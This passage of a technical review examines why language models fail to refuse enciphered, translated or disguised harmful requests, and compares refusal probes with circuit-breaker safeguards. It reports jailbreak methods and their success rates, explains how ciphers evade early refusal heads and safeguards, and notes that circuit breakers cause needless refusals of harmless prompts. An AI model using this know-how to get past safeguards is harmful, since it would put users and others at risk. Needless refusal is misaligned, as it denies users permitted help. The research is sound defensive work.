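To test whether later heads depend on the gate, Frank set the gate's output to zero. This reduced the direct contribution to refusal of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In a smaller control experiment on Qwen, zeroing the gate reduced these contributions by an average of 10.5%, compared with 3.9% for zeroing random heads at similar depths. Frank concludes that the gate starts a refusal signal that later heads amplify.

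But the amplifiers don't depend entirely on this head. When Frank intervened on the gate alone in Phi, human raters still counted 32 of 33 responses as refusals, compared with 33 of 33 before. Intervening on ten heads across several layers cut refusals to 8 of 33. So the gate contributes to refusal but isn't necessary for it, which complicates the explanation of what happens under a cipher.

### A cipher that reaches the gate unread

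In the cipher experiment, the models had to work out a letter-substitution cipher from examples in the prompt. Frank measured how far the activations lay along a fixed direction, found by comparing sensitive and harmless prompts in plain text. The table gives that score at its peak layer and the drop in the gate's necessity. Frank measured necessity here by the gate's effect on the same direction, not by ℓ.

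| Model | Sensitive prompts | Layer | Score, plain | Score, enciphered | Drop in score | Drop in gate's necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese politics | 35 | 142.3 | 48.5 | 66% | 70% |
| Phi-4-mini | Harmful requests | 16 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 88% | about 99% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Harmful requests | 14 | 97.6 | 28.9 | 70% | about 99% |

The timing is clearest in Phi, where enciphered harmful requests scored about the same as harmless prompts at the gate's layer. Their score rose above the harmless level only at layers 24 to 29, more than ten layers later.

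Such a delay would matter because a gate head at layer 13 can't use a meaning that the model computes only at layer 24. The head can't use it at the next token either, because there too it receives only results from lower layers. The meaning reaches the early layers only if the model writes it out, since each written token is then processed from the first layer.

Frank then inserted the gate's activation from the plain version of each request while Phi processed the enciphered one. An automated check counted 58 refusals in 120 responses, compared with none for the cipher alone. The rest of the model could evidently still produce a refusal once it received the missing signal. The comparable test on Qwen produced no refusals, whether Frank inserted the activation of the gate alone or of up to ten heads.

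The Qwen result provides very little evidence, since the prompts were political questions that Qwen mostly answers anyway. The automated check found only 9 refusals among the 120 plain versions, while two human raters counted 22 and 44. With so few refusals to restore, a null result in Qwen doesn't contradict the result in Phi.

### Doubts about the late signal

The percentages in the table are not the share of the harm signal that the cipher destroys. In Qwen, plain harmless prompts averaged a score of 110.5. Plain sensitive prompts scored 31.8 above that average, and enciphered ones scored 62.0 below it. Losing the political content alone should have lowered the score only to about the harmless level, so something else about the enciphered prompts, perhaps their format or the examples that teach the cipher, must also have lowered it.

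The late rise in Phi has the same weakness. Frank doesn't report a comparison with enciphered harmless prompts, so the score could be rising because the model has recovered a harmful meaning or because it is processing a cipher. This ambiguity is the main reason to treat the timing explanation as only a good hypothesis.

Apparent signals of harm in encoded text can be misleading. *Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied plain-text probes to the activations of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, under 19 encoding conditions. (This is not the Zhang team that compared refusals of encoded harmful and harmless requests.) An ordinary significance test suggested that the probes could detect harm in 17 conditions for one guard and 12 for the other. Controlling for prompt length reduced these counts to 6 and 7. Also requiring scores clearly above those on encodings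 that the guard's underlying model could never decode reduced them to 4 for each guard. The largest effect in the first analysis came from one of those undecodable ciphers.

They count true ciphers as unmeasured, because a probe that finds nothing there may be the wrong tool. On text interleaved with invisible characters, which they could measure, the guards represented the harm but let the request through in 8 and 7 of 100 cases. The figures were 17 and 23 when the probe had already seen the plain versions of the test prompts. Models do sometimes fail to act on harm they represent in encoded text, but careless measurement makes these failures look more common than they are.

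No human checked the labels in the Phi rescue test. As with adding a refusal direction to a Yoruba prompt, success doesn't show that the request itself produced any sign of harm. Inserting the same activations into harmless enciphered prompts would show whether the refusals depended on the request at all.

Phi keeps refusing plain requests when its gate is disabled, so an inactive gate can't be the whole reason enciphered requests get through. The cipher must also weaken other parts of the refusal process, and Frank's measurements suggest that it does. Under the cipher, the strongest amplifier in Phi contributed 26% less, while the gate contributed 78% less.

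These models also mostly responded to the cipher by decoding it or treating it as a puzzle, so not refusing didn't necessarily mean giving a harmful answer. Small models may not even be able to decode a cipher. None of the models tested in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* could decode a simple letter shift.

Larger models decode better, and they may also start refusing at a later layer, which would give them more layers to decode the request first. Frank compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four families, and in every pair the best candidate for a gate was deeper in the larger model. In Qwen3, it was 47% of the way through the 8-billion-parameter model and 88% of the way through the 32-billion-parameter one. However, Frank didn't run the knockout test on the larger models, so these heads may not be gates.

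Some of the best evidence that timing matters comes from the word puzzle that delayed Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal, apparently until the model connected the hidden word with the instruction to explain how to make what it named. When the researchers activated a feature for that combined meaning at the decoded word, the model could refuse immediately. This intervention supplies a specific meaning, whereas Frank's supplies a signal already on its way to becoming a refusal. But this evidence comes from one prompt, and a word puzzle is much simpler than a cipher.

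### Harm signals in disguised requests

Attacks that leave the request readable seem to work differently. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) found that successful jailbreaks suppress a small number of attention heads, mostly in early layers, while heads in the middle layers still respond to the harm. Suppressing eight of the vulnerable heads in Llama 3 8B raised the rate of harmful answers from 0 to 95%. A detector that uses the signals that remain needed no training and had an average F1 of 88.8% on ten test collections, about the same as WildGuard's 88.0%.

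The surviving signals were weaker, with average activation strength in the middle layers at about 72% of its level on plain harmful requests in Llama 3 and 56% in Llama 2. The main analysis also uses few examples, because in only 176 and 378 of roughly 10,000 attacks did the model refuse the plain request and answer the disguised one.

More importantly, these disguises reword the request or surround it with other text, so words that indicate harm often remain. A cipher replaces those words, so the harm signals that Yin and colleagues found to persist under these disguises may not survive encoding. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes a related method that looks for safety features that should respond to a harmful prompt but don't, and for what suppresses them. Applied to encoded requests, this method could help distinguish a suppressed feature from one that never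 received the information it needed.

### Choosing layers for a safeguard

If a request's meaning appears late, a probe at layer 26 of Phi might catch what a probe at layer 13 misses. But the last layers increasingly prepare the next word, and Verma and colleagues' multilingual classifier was least accurate there. The refusal directions in Bashkir and Tajik suggest that different inputs may also need different layers.

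Reading every layer helps only if the detector combines the scores well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 32 layers and an encoded request scores −0.05 in 26 of them and +0.15 in the other six. The average is (26 × −0.05 + 6 × 0.15) / 32 = −0.0125, so a detector that averages across layers, like Latent Guard, would classify the request as harmless despite the clear signal in six layers. Using the highest score would catch the request, but it would also cause more false alarms, because a high score in any one layer would be enough to flag a harmless prompt. A probe that learns a separate weight for each layer avoids both problems if its training data includes requests whose meaning appears late. Plain English examples probably won't teach it to rely on layers 24 to 29 if earlier layers already separate the harmful examples from the harmless ones perfectly.

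If the model hasn't decoded the request by the end of the prompt, the safeguard has to keep reading while the model writes.

### Reading during the answer

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured harm and refusal signals at both stages in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. It compared successful jailbreaks that used a persona, reworded the request or disguised it as code. At the prompt, the persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact, whereas rewording suppressed the harm signal. Disguising the request as code suppressed both, so the model's signals looked much like those for a harmless prompt.

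The harm signal returned during the answer. For the persona and reworded requests, it was about as strong as in ordinary harmful answers. For the code-disguised requests, the closest of the three to an encoding, it was moderate but still distinguishable from the signal in harmless answers. A refusal signal also appeared, but too late to change the answer. A separate safeguard that stops the output avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the model to change course.

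The moderate signal may overstate what a detector could achieve, because Chua and colleagues plotted each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaked, and that position wouldn't be available to a detector in advance. They also used the measurements to fine-tune the models so that a harm signal at either stage produces a refusal signal. This cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks by a factor of about 4.7 in both models. The same training could help with encoded requests if the harm signal returns for them as well, though the model may still write some of the answer before refusing.

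Another reason to monitor the answer is that models may use much the same mechanism to write a harmful answer whether or not the request was encoded. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, pruning models to disable harmful generation reduced the share of Base64 requests that got harmful answers from 20.9% to 2.0% in Qwen2.5 14B and from 17.8% to 3.1% in Qwen2.5 32B. However, pruning could also have caused this drop by making the models worse at reading Base64.

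The check has to happen while the model is writing, not just once at the end. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026), using a signal from the model's output probabilities instead of its activations. At points during the answer, they measured how likely the model was to describe what it had just written as illegal and unethical. The strongest signal during writing separated harmful from harmless answers much better than a single check at the end. With some extra training, the method raised the share of jailbreaks blocked from 31.0% to 95.1% in Qwen2.5 7B and from 12.3% to 98.2% in Mistral 7B.

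Repeated checks create more opportunities for false alarms. This method checks a random fifth of the tokens, or about 200 in a 1,000-token answer. If each check wrongly flagged a harmless answer 0.1% of the time and the checks were independent, about 18% of harmless answers would raise an alarm (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). The real figure would be lower because neighbouring checks are closely correlated, but a threshold suited to one check per prompt can still be much too low for continuous monitoring.

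Averaging over tokens reduces this problem but adds a short delay. The probes in *Constitutional Classifiers++* work this way on text as the model produces it. Suppose that tokens score 0 until the harmful text begins and 1 afterwards, and that the threshold is 0.5. With the smoothing that He and colleagues use, the running score would cross the threshold at the 16th harmful token. An attacker would learn little from so short a passage, so the delay is a smaller risk than the score never reaching the threshold.

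### Decoding in written reasoning

Reasoning models offer another chance to catch an encoded request because they write a chain of thought before they answer. If the model decodes the request there, the plain words become new tokens that pass through every layer, including the layers that start a refusal. A probe trained on plain text would also get input much closer to its training data, before the user receives any of the answer.

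Refusal can still change during the chain of thought. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) gave 1,946 plain prompts to four open reasoning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, generating five chains of thought for each prompt and five answers from each chain. Refusal varied less among answers from the same chain than among all answers to the prompt, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the model refused.

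A model that decodes a request slowly may still decide whether to comply before it has finished decoding. On prompts where the reasoning made the most difference, a version of Llama 8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output usually settled on refusing or complying within the first few sentences. Small differences in wording could change the decision. For one request about identity theft, the model always refused when its reasoning began by noting that someone was asking how to do it, and nearly always complied when the reasoning began as its own attempt to work out how. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety rules, the decision formed more gradually. The gradual pattern seems safer if a model spends its first sentences working out a cipher, because the decoded request can still affect the decision.

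Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't test encoded requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) studies a closer case, in which the model must piece together a harmful aim from fragments scattered through a long text. It treats recognising such an aim as a different task from recognising a stated request. A ciphered request falls between the two, because it is complete but the model must decode it before recognising it. For a reasoning model, the most promising place for a harmfulness probe is therefore in the chain of thought, just after the decoded request appears.

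## Circuit breakers on non-English and encoded requests

A circuit breaker acts while the model writes its answer, so it might still stop an encoded request whose meaning emerges too late to trigger a refusal. There is little direct evidence of this. Zou and colleagues tested their method on requests translated into six languages, and the few later tests outside plain English are less direct. No published test appears to report separate results for a circuit-breaker model on a cipher or on Base64.

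### How rerouting changes activations

Zou and colleagues call their technique representation rerouting. It trains one copy of a model and keeps another frozen to supply the original activations.

The circuit breakers were trained on two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safeguards. The retain set contains text the model should handle as before: ordinary conversations from UltraChat, prompts from XSTest and, for Llama 3, extra examples of refusals. Zou and colleagues probably built the breakers from English alone. They don't specify the language of the harmful text, but they list no non-English data, and UltraChat and XSTest are in English.

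Let h be the frozen copy's activation and h′ the trained copy's activation for the same token and layer. On harmful text, training reduces the cosine similarity between the two until it reaches zero:

rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h, h′))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that h = (3, 4), which has length 5. Training starts with h′ equal to h, so the cosine is 1. If h′ moves to (5, 0), the cosine falls to (3×5 + 4×0) / (5×5) = 0.6. At (4, −3), the cosine is (3×4 − 4×3) / (5×5) = 0, and the loss is zero. The later layers would have continued the harmful text from (3, 4), but they now receive a vector at right angles to it. Rotating h′ further would make the cosine negative but leave the loss at zero, so the loss doesn't push h′ past a right angle.

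On the retain set, the loss is the distance between the two activations:

retain loss = |h − h′|

If a harmless activation drifts from (1, 2) to (1, 2.5), this loss is 0.5, and training pulls the activation back. The two losses are combined with weights that change at each step t of a total of T:

total loss = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama 3 8B, α was 10 and T was 150. The rerouting weight therefore fell from 10 at the start to 7.5 halfway through and 5 at the end, while the retention weight rose from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training began by disrupting harmful text and gradually put more weight on preserving everything else. The researchers applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and training took 20 minutes on one GPU.

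Neither loss depends on language. A circuit breaker trained on English works on a harmful request in Thai or in a cipher only if the request's activations are similar enough to those of harmful English requests for the same change to the model to disrupt them.

### The original evaluation

In 2024, Zou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on harmful requests from HarmBench, sent both unmodified and with nine kinds of attack. Circuit breakers reduced average compliance from 76.7% to 9.8% in Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% in Llama 3. Later evaluations, starting with *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024), found circuit breakers less robust than these figures suggest.

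In one of the nine attacks, the researchers used Google Translate to put the requests into six languages and to translate the answers back into English for judging. Circuit breakers reduced compliance from 34.1% to 7.3% in Mistral and from 19.3% to 3.5% in Llama 3. These reductions of 79% and 82% are slightly smaller than the averages across all the tests.

| Language | Mistral 7B, original | Mistral 7B, circuit breakers | Llama 3 8B, original | Llama 3 8B, circuit breakers |
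|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 50.7% | 7.4% | 24.8% | 3.3% |
| Italian | 50.7% | 6.6% | 26.6% | 3.7% |
| Ukrainian | 50.7% | 9.1% | 21.1% | 3.3% |
| Thai | 31.2% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Zulu | 6.6% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 2.9% |
| Guarani | 14.5% | 4.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |

In Mandarin, Italian and Ukrainian, compliance fell by 82 to 87% in both models. This is good evidence that circuit breakers trained on English data also work in languages the model knows reasonably well. In Thai, compliance fell by 87% in Llama 3 but only 59% in Mistral.

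Rerouting may not be the only way to reduce compliance with translated requests. R2D2, a version of Mistral trained to withstand one type of optimised attack, complied with 4.7% of them, a lower rate than the Mistral model with circuit breakers. R2D2 did better than that model on only one other attack. Zou and colleagues also report 0% compliance for Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 that combines circuit breakers with other methods, but we can't tell from that figure how much the circuit breakers contributed.

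The test covered translations of plain requests but not translated jailbreaks, which can be much more effective. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4 with a jailbreak that produced unsafe answers to 6% of requests in English and 29.5% in Swahili. Another jailbreak worked on GPT-4o 15% of the time in English and 82% of the time in Bengali. Neither model used circuit breakers, but the results show that robustness in English can be a poor predictor of robustness in other languages.

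### Incapacity mistaken for protection

The low compliance rates in Zulu are weak evidence that the circuit breakers work, because Mistral rarely complied with Zulu requests before it had any. It complied with 6.6% of them, compared with 57.8% of the plain English ones. Mistral had so little refusal training that it probably wasn't refusing the Zulu requests, but couldn't understand them or couldn't write a useful answer.

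Circuit breakers then had few harmful answers left to prevent. In Llama 3, the fall from 4.6% to 2.9% in Zulu is only a handful of answers if the test used a few hundred requests. Zou and colleagues noticed that, contrary to earlier studies, low-resource languages weren't more effective as attacks, and they left the explanation to later research.

Wang and colleagues' high compliance rate for Yoruba includes every answer that wasn't a refusal, whereas Zou and colleagues used HarmBench's classifier, which detects harmful content. A model that gave confused or useless answers to almost every request in a language would score high on the first measure and low on the second.

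Machine translation may also have weakened the attack. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, tested commercial models in four African languages. The average success rate rose from 59.8% with automated tests to 75.8% when native speakers conducted the attacks, and the rise in Zulu was 12.7 points. They attribute the difference to translation quality, although people can also adapt their approach in ways that an automated test can't.

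Ciphers make the problem worse, because a small model may not be able to read them. Zhang and colleagues, who compared refusals of encoded harmful and harmless requests, also tried a mathematical bold alphabet. Mistral 7B couldn't read it and refused every request, harmful or harmless. Qwen2.5 7B could read it, and refused 86% of the harmful requests but only 9% of the harmless ones. None of the four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters could read Base64. These models had no circuit breakers, but two of them were close relatives of the models that Zou and colleagues used. A Base64 test of circuit breakers in models like these would probably find very little harmful output, with or without the breakers.

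When circuit breakers work, they make the model output gibberish. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) includes a grading instruction that a long unreadable string is probably a failed attempt at Base64. The same string from a model with circuit breakers could mean that the safeguard stopped a harmful answer or that the model never understood the request.

To tell these apart, researchers need to check that the original model can decode the same requests, and they should include harmless requests in the same encoding. Comparing the activations of the original and circuit-broken models would also help. When Zou and colleagues gave both models the opening of a harmful answer in plain English, the cosine similarity between their activations dropped sharply from layer 10 onwards. If the similarity stays close to 1 on the requests being tested but the output is garbled, the circuit breaker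 is probably not the cause.

Larger models are less likely to be safe just because they can't handle encoded requests well. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) bases the finding in its title on tests of 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers.

### Why circuit breakers might transfer better than prompt probes

A circuit breaker can take effect at any token of the answer, unlike a probe that reads only the prompt. This should help most when the request is encoded but the answer is in plain English, because the harmful answer then resembles the text in the circuit breaker set.

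Zou and colleagues give one example that comes close to an encoding. They started Mistral's answer with the opening words of a harmful text. When the words were plain, the activations of the model with circuit breakers diverged from the original model's before Mistral had written anything. When hyphens separated the letters of the most telling word, the activations diverged only after Mistral began to continue the text. The hyphens delayed the circuit breaker but didn't defeat it, though this was a single prompt and a very light alteration. A real cipher could delay it longer, since Frank's work suggests that the meaning may appear only in layers above those where the circuit breaker acts.

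Much of this advantage comes from monitoring the answer, which a probe can also do. Zou and colleagues trained probes on the same data as the circuit breakers and applied the probes to every token of the answer. They set the thresholds so that the probes blocked about as many harmless English conversations as the breakers did. The table shows average compliance over five tests, none of which involved translation or a cipher.

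| Safeguard | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original training | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| Linear probe on the answer | 19.0% | 9.0% |
| Small neural network probe on the answer | 14.3% | 6.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.1% |

Circuit breakers did best, but the neural network probe came fairly close, especially in Mistral. The comparison somewhat favours the probes because none of the attacks tried to evade them. It still suggests that a developer worried about encoded requests could get much of the benefit of circuit breakers by applying an existing probe to the answer instead of the prompt.

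The advantage is much less certain when the answer is encoded too, as in the cipher jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, which disguise both the input and the output. Both safeguards would then depend on whether the activations behind a harmful answer in cipher resemble those behind a harmful answer in English.

When Zou and colleagues extended circuit breakers to images and to AI agents, they added harmful examples from each new setting to the training data instead of relying on that kind of resemblance. Compliance with harmful requests fell by more than 80% in their hardest tests of each, but these results don't show that breakers trained only on plain text would have worked there.

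### Why they might transfer worse

Circuit breaker training changes what the model does with activations similar to those in the circuit breaker set. It may leave other activations almost unchanged, even when the text is harmful. Zou and colleagues saw signs of this within English. When they trained Llama 3 on one category of harm at a time, the breakers worked best on that category. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better to other categories than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime.

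The most relevant evidence comes from conversations that approach a harmful subject over several turns. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) tested the circuit-breaker version of Llama 3 that Zou and colleagues had released. Automated multi-turn attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against this model and 64.2% of the time against the original Llama 3. The circuit breakers therefore reduced the success rate by only about a sixth, compared with 90% across the earlier tests. The exact rates are uncertain because the automated judge's judgments of success sometimes differed from the researchers'.

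Bullwinkel and colleagues then looked at five successful attacks in detail. They trained probes to distinguish activations on the circuit breaker set from those on the retain set, and the probe for the circuit-breaker model was 99.9% accurate on new examples of the same kind. But when the harmful answers followed the whole conversation, the probe classified few of their tokens as harmful. It classified considerably more of them as harmful when the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct request and kept the answer the same.

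This is evidence against Zou and colleagues' claim that the activations behind a harmful answer don't depend on the attack that produced it, because the words of the answer were identical and only the context had changed. An encoded request also changes the context, and if the answer is encoded too, its words change as well.

All the study's conversations were in plain English, so it doesn't show whether encodings would have the same effect. Bullwinkel and colleagues also caution that their probes may respond to some difference other than harm, such as the style of a long conversation. Even if they do, a circuit breaker that was trained on short exchanges and fails on long ones has still failed to transfer.

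For low-resource languages, the evidence from refusal directions is mixed. The rankings Aziz and colleagues found favour transfer, but the weak English signal Oppong and colleagues measured counts against it. Oppong and colleagues also found that literal translations and versions adapted to the local culture produced closely matching activations within a language, so unnatural translation probably doesn't explain the weak signal. Both teams studied requests, but activations during the answer matter more for circuit breakers, and those could be closer to English or further from it.

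### Later tests of circuit breakers and similar methods

The nearest recent test of transfer is by Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*. They took 159 harmful requests with answers and made altered versions, some with random capital letters and others translated into French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Ukrainian. They then measured how far each safeguard moved the activations on the altered text, compared with how far it moved them on the original:

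transfer ratio = distance(h′, h) on altered text / distance(h′, h) on original text

A ratio of 1 means the safeguard changes both equally, and 0 means it has no effect on the altered text. For each request, Simko and colleagues kept only the version with the lowest ratio, then averaged over requests and layers. They calculated distance both as the straight-line distance between the activations and as 1 minus their cosine similarity.

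An invented example shows why the results can differ. Suppose a circuit breaker moves a harmful English activation from (3, 4, 0) to (4, −3, 0). A French translation has the same first two numbers and a third number, 12, that marks the language, and the breaker moves it from (3, 4, 12) to (4, −3, 12). The straight-line distance is √(1² + 7²) ≈ 7.1 in both cases, so the first ratio is 1. But the cosine similarity is 0 in English and 144/169 ≈ 0.85 in French, so the second ratio is (1 − 0.85)/(1 − 0) = 0.15. The French answer also breaks down if later layers get the harmful content from the first two numbers, but it may not break down if they depend on the vector's overall direction.

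| Safeguard, Llama 3 8B | Ratio, straight-line distance | Ratio, cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers as released | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Similar loss, retrained by Simko and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| RepBend | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| New method | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| New method with adversarial examples | 0.80 | 0.70 |

RepBend is a close successor to circuit breakers that also makes the altered activations on harmful text resemble one another. Simko and colleagues' method adds a term that keeps harmless activations away from the harmful ones. Both methods transferred better than circuit breakers. Some of the improvement may come from the training data, since Simko and colleagues trained on more varied harmful text, including jailbreaks.

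A ratio of about a half to two-thirds suggests that circuit breakers partly carry over even in the worst case. But the ratio measures activations, not answers, and nobody has established how low it can go before the model produces harmful text. The test also mixes translations with capitalisation, so we can't tell which was harder. None of the five languages is low-resource, and random capitals are a much milder change than a cipher.

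*SafeInt* (2025) tests a related defence on a small number of translated requests. The defence adjusts the activation at the last token of a jailbreak so that it is closer to that of a plain harmful request. On 50 harmful requests, each translated into one of six languages, the share of harmful answers from Vicuna 7B fell from 30% to 4%, and on a second set of 50 it fell from 30% to 8%. The defence was trained on a different kind of jailbreak, so these results show that it transferred to translated requests. The same test on Llama 2 7B can't show whether the defence works, because that model gave no harmful answers to the translated requests even without it.

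*Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025), which introduced RepBend, doesn't report separate results for translations or ciphers. It did find that circuit breakers can make a model answer fewer harmless prompts, which could matter for both. The released Llama 3 model with circuit breakers answered only 52.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, compared with 92.0% for the original model. On XSTest, which was in its retain set, it answered as many prompts as the original. The retain loss seems to have protected only the kinds of harmless text it was trained on. When the RepBend researchers trained circuit breakers on their own data, which included text from the same source as the jailbreak-like prompts, the model answered 89.2% of those prompts.

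Harmless requests in Zulu or Base64 were probably not in the original retain set either. A circuit breaker might therefore garble its answers to them while appearing to protect very well against harmful requests. The 500 conversations that Zou and colleagues used to measure needless refusal were all in English.
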